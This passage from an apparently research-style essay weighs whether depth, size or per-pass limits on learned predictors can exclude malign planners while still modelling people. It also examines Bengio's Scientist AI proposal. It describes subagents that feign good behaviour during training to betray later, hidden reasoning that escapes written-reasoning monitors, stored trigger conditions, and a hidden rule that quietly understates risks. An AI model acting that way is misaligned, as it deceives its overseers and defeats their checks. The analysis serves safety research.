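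Cohen and Hutter also consider a subagent that approves honest predictions during training so that it can misbehave later. Approval is its only useful job during training, and something constant could do that job. Training should therefore replace the subagent with something constant, or put its parameters to better use. The subagent can't easily prevent this, because it can only approve the prediction or interfere with it, and neither choice gives it much control over how training changes its many parameters.

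This argument resembles Christiano's argument about removing unnecessary gates and has the same weakness, since the subagent's parameters may also be useful. Cohen and Hutter concede that this argument is not conclusive.

They add that a subagent has little reason to believe that its choices affect the world, because it has only seen them affect the computation it belongs to. It may know a great deal about Earth, but it would need an extra rule connecting its choices to a particular computer there, which makes that belief more complicated than the alternative. This argument is strongest for a network trained once on a fixed set of data. If developers keep training a model on the results of its own actions, it does see those actions affect the world.

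None of this changes the class of hypotheses, so it doesn't reduce predictive accuracy, but it also leaves M and P unchanged. The protection comes from what training is likely to select, so a learner that considers every hypothesis in the class can still choose a malign one.

### Rough models of people

Cohen suggested a way to lower M in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a 2019 forum post about a learner that answers a human operator's questions in a sealed room. The learner gives slow models of the world less weight, so at first it would use crude models of people. Christiano asked why anyone would prefer this to simulating a person exactly and letting the simulation think for a long time. Cohen expected the learner to far surpass human performance well before it could simulate anyone perfectly, since people get by with very rough simulations of each other.

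If so, M could be far below the depth of a person's own thinking. But A would be lower too, because fraudsters and spies also rely on rough models of the people they deceive, and a malign hypothesis doesn't need better ones.

The loss of accuracy may be small on average and fall mainly on decisions that take a lot of thought, as the chess results suggested. A rough model can also invalidate a formal guarantee. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) prove that the learner eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor. The proof assumes that the learner's classes contain the true environment and the mentor's true policy, so it does not apply if the learner has only a rough model of the mentor.

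A rough model may even plan better than the person. One commenter on Christiano's question imagined a powerful agent whose behaviour includes random noise. The simplest circuit that predicts the agent well would leave out the noise, and so would pursue the agent's goals more efficiently than the agent does. Similarly, the weakest Maia networks seem to outplay the people they imitate.

The discussion beneath Cohen's post also showed that a program could avoid the penalty on slow models. The original penalty counted the time a world model took to run, but not the time another program took to write that model. Christiano supposed that a faithful simulation needs at least 10¹⁵ steps and that each step multiplies its weight by 0.999 or less, which would reduce its weight by a factor of at least e to the power of a trillion. A rival program could calculate the predictions for many episodes in advance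 and store them in a table, avoiding nearly all of this penalty while adding only a few bits to its length. Cohen agreed and changed the prior.

A limit on circuit size would rule out such a large table. But another commenter worries that if a faithful simulation of the world is too slow, the leading hypothesis might instead be an alien superintelligence that predicts people efficiently. This worry also applies to hard limits, and it resembles the one raised in the comments on Wyeth's essay.

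### Accepting planners of human ability

A designer might accept planners about as capable as people and try to exclude only much better ones. A would then be the depth needed for superhuman planning, which could be greater than M.

Cohen and Hutter give some support for this. They describe human planning as fairly good but a bit lazy, and see no reason for a model of people to contain a planner that would use every available resource to reach its goal. No human has gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be imitating people very poorly. A critic objected that nobody has had the power to take such control, so we can't learn from the data what people would do with that power.

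An imitator could also surpass people without planning more deeply than they do, through advantages that a depth limit doesn't restrict. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that a language model learns from almost everyone who writes, and may have access to much faster search tools. Millions of copies could exchange information far faster than people can talk.

A more basic difficulty is that better planners do not always need more depth. People plan inefficiently, and an exact model of them has to reproduce the inefficiency. In the earlier four-in-a-row example, copying a player's search exactly could take far more depth than searching every sequence of five moves. A depth limit that allows the exact model therefore also allows the complete search, which is the better planner. A size limit might exclude the complete search, unless the possible states are few and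 predictable enough for path doubling.

Accepting human-level planners does not reduce accuracy as long as the limit stays at M or above. But the limit then no longer protects against harm that a competent person could plan, including a single false answer at a critical moment.

### Limiting each component

A designer can instead limit each pass of a model and let the system write down its results between passes. M then only has to cover the reasoning between written steps. A planner that hides its reasoning must still reach its decision within a single pass, so this change can lower M without making hidden planning easier. The change helps most against betrayals that require a lot of hidden reasoning, and doesn't help against those that depend on a stored condition.

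How much accuracy the system loses depends on how well it can reconstruct steps that people never recorded, and Ought's experiments suggest that dividing the work could also make it take much longer. As with any written reasoning, the system as a whole can still plan at length, so its safety depends on whether monitors understand what it writes.

### Leaving out human data

A learner trained only on things like physical measurements and mathematical proofs does not need a model of a spy, so it fails the second test almost by definition. At best, a designer could give it some statistics about people, and it would then do no better than always guessing 70%. It would lose the ability to predict careful human judgement, which made the proposal attractive.

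It is also hard to remove every trace of people from the data. Prices and traffic depend on human decisions, and so does the choice of which measurements to record. Removing those traces would take away one reason for training to build a planner, but the class would still contain planners. For example, a program in the class could simulate a civilisation that predicts physical measurements correctly until it sees an advantage in stopping.

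### The three limits and the two tests

The table shows the results of both tests for each kind of limit. It lists transformers with and without written reasoning separately, because a fixed number of layers limits only the computation in a single pass.

| Limit | Excludes dangerous planners? | Admits accurate models of people? |
|---|---|---|
| Total language | No; any planner that finishes in a practical time has an equivalent | Yes, if someone can write down a limit on the model's running time |
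| Circuits of practical size with a depth of about 20 | Probably, apart from stored conditions | Only where shortcuts replace nearly all of the person's thinking |
| Transformer, one pass | Simulated civilisations, almost certainly; short abstract plans and stored conditions, no | Fairly well for quick decisions, less well for long thought that nobody recorded |
| Transformer with written reasoning | No; protection depends on reading the text | Potentially, if it can reconstruct the missing steps |

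None of them passes both tests. The depth-20 circuits come closest to passing the first, but by the earlier rough conversion, 20 gates in sequence amount to little more than one step of a neuron.

### The Scientist AI proposal

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues instead restrict what training rewards. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they argue that an AI system is dangerous in the way they fear only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to act on the world. Their proposed Scientist AI would have no goals, and its only actions would be to report probabilities. One part would generate theories about what causes what, and another would use them to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. Each question has one correct probability given the data, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer to serve some other purpose, though a real system would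 only approximate the correct probability.

The proposal does not limit the system's intelligence. On the contrary, it relies on more computing power to make the probabilities more accurate, and treats this as an important safety property.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop a more formal version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They convert most text into records of who said what, so that the predictor doesn't adopt the goals of the people who wrote it. If an author writes that a chemical is safe, the predictor learns that the author wrote this, and separately estimates whether it is true. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers.

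The predictor still has to explain what people say. Bengio and colleagues argue that it could in principle recover ordinary next-word predictions from the converted data, though they have not tested this. If they are right, the predictor needs as much depth as any other equally good model of human writing, so M stays the same.

They address hidden agency directly. On their account, a correct predictor can contain models of malicious agents without being one. If the evidence pointed to a hidden malicious agent, the predictor should say so when asked, and should estimate a higher risk of harm. The danger that remains is a process inside the trained network that offers plausible explanations while understating certain risks. To guard against this, the system also uses the predictor to estimate whether releasing each answer would make a specified harm more likely, and withholds the answer if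 the increase is too large. A serious harm would then usually require many coordinated errors. Their main theorem is

```
chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R
```

They group randomly initialised predictors by their score on the training objective. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that fraction. They expect C to be small because training has no signal that favours harmful consequences. To illustrate why R might be tiny, they imagine a harm that requires 100 wrong safety judgements for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

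The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, and a malign predictor's errors would not be. One hidden rule that lowers every risk estimate under certain conditions could produce all 10,000 errors, and such a rule might be short. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Their argument also concerns harms that need many errors or very large ones, so it offers less protection against one modest error at a critical moment.

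None of the theorem's assumptions limits depth or running time. The predictor's theories can include computer code of any length, although the prior favours short theories. The closest thing to a computational limit is the predictor's lack of memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over several questions. For difficult questions, a separate component proposes intermediate statements in ordinary language, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. People can inspect these statements, but Bengio and colleagues accept that the network may encode beliefs it can't express in them.

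A designer could limit the depth of each pass of such a predictor to restrict how much unexpressed reasoning it does between statements. The limit would have to allow enough depth for the predictor's judgements about people, so it would exclude only hidden planning that needs more depth than those judgements.
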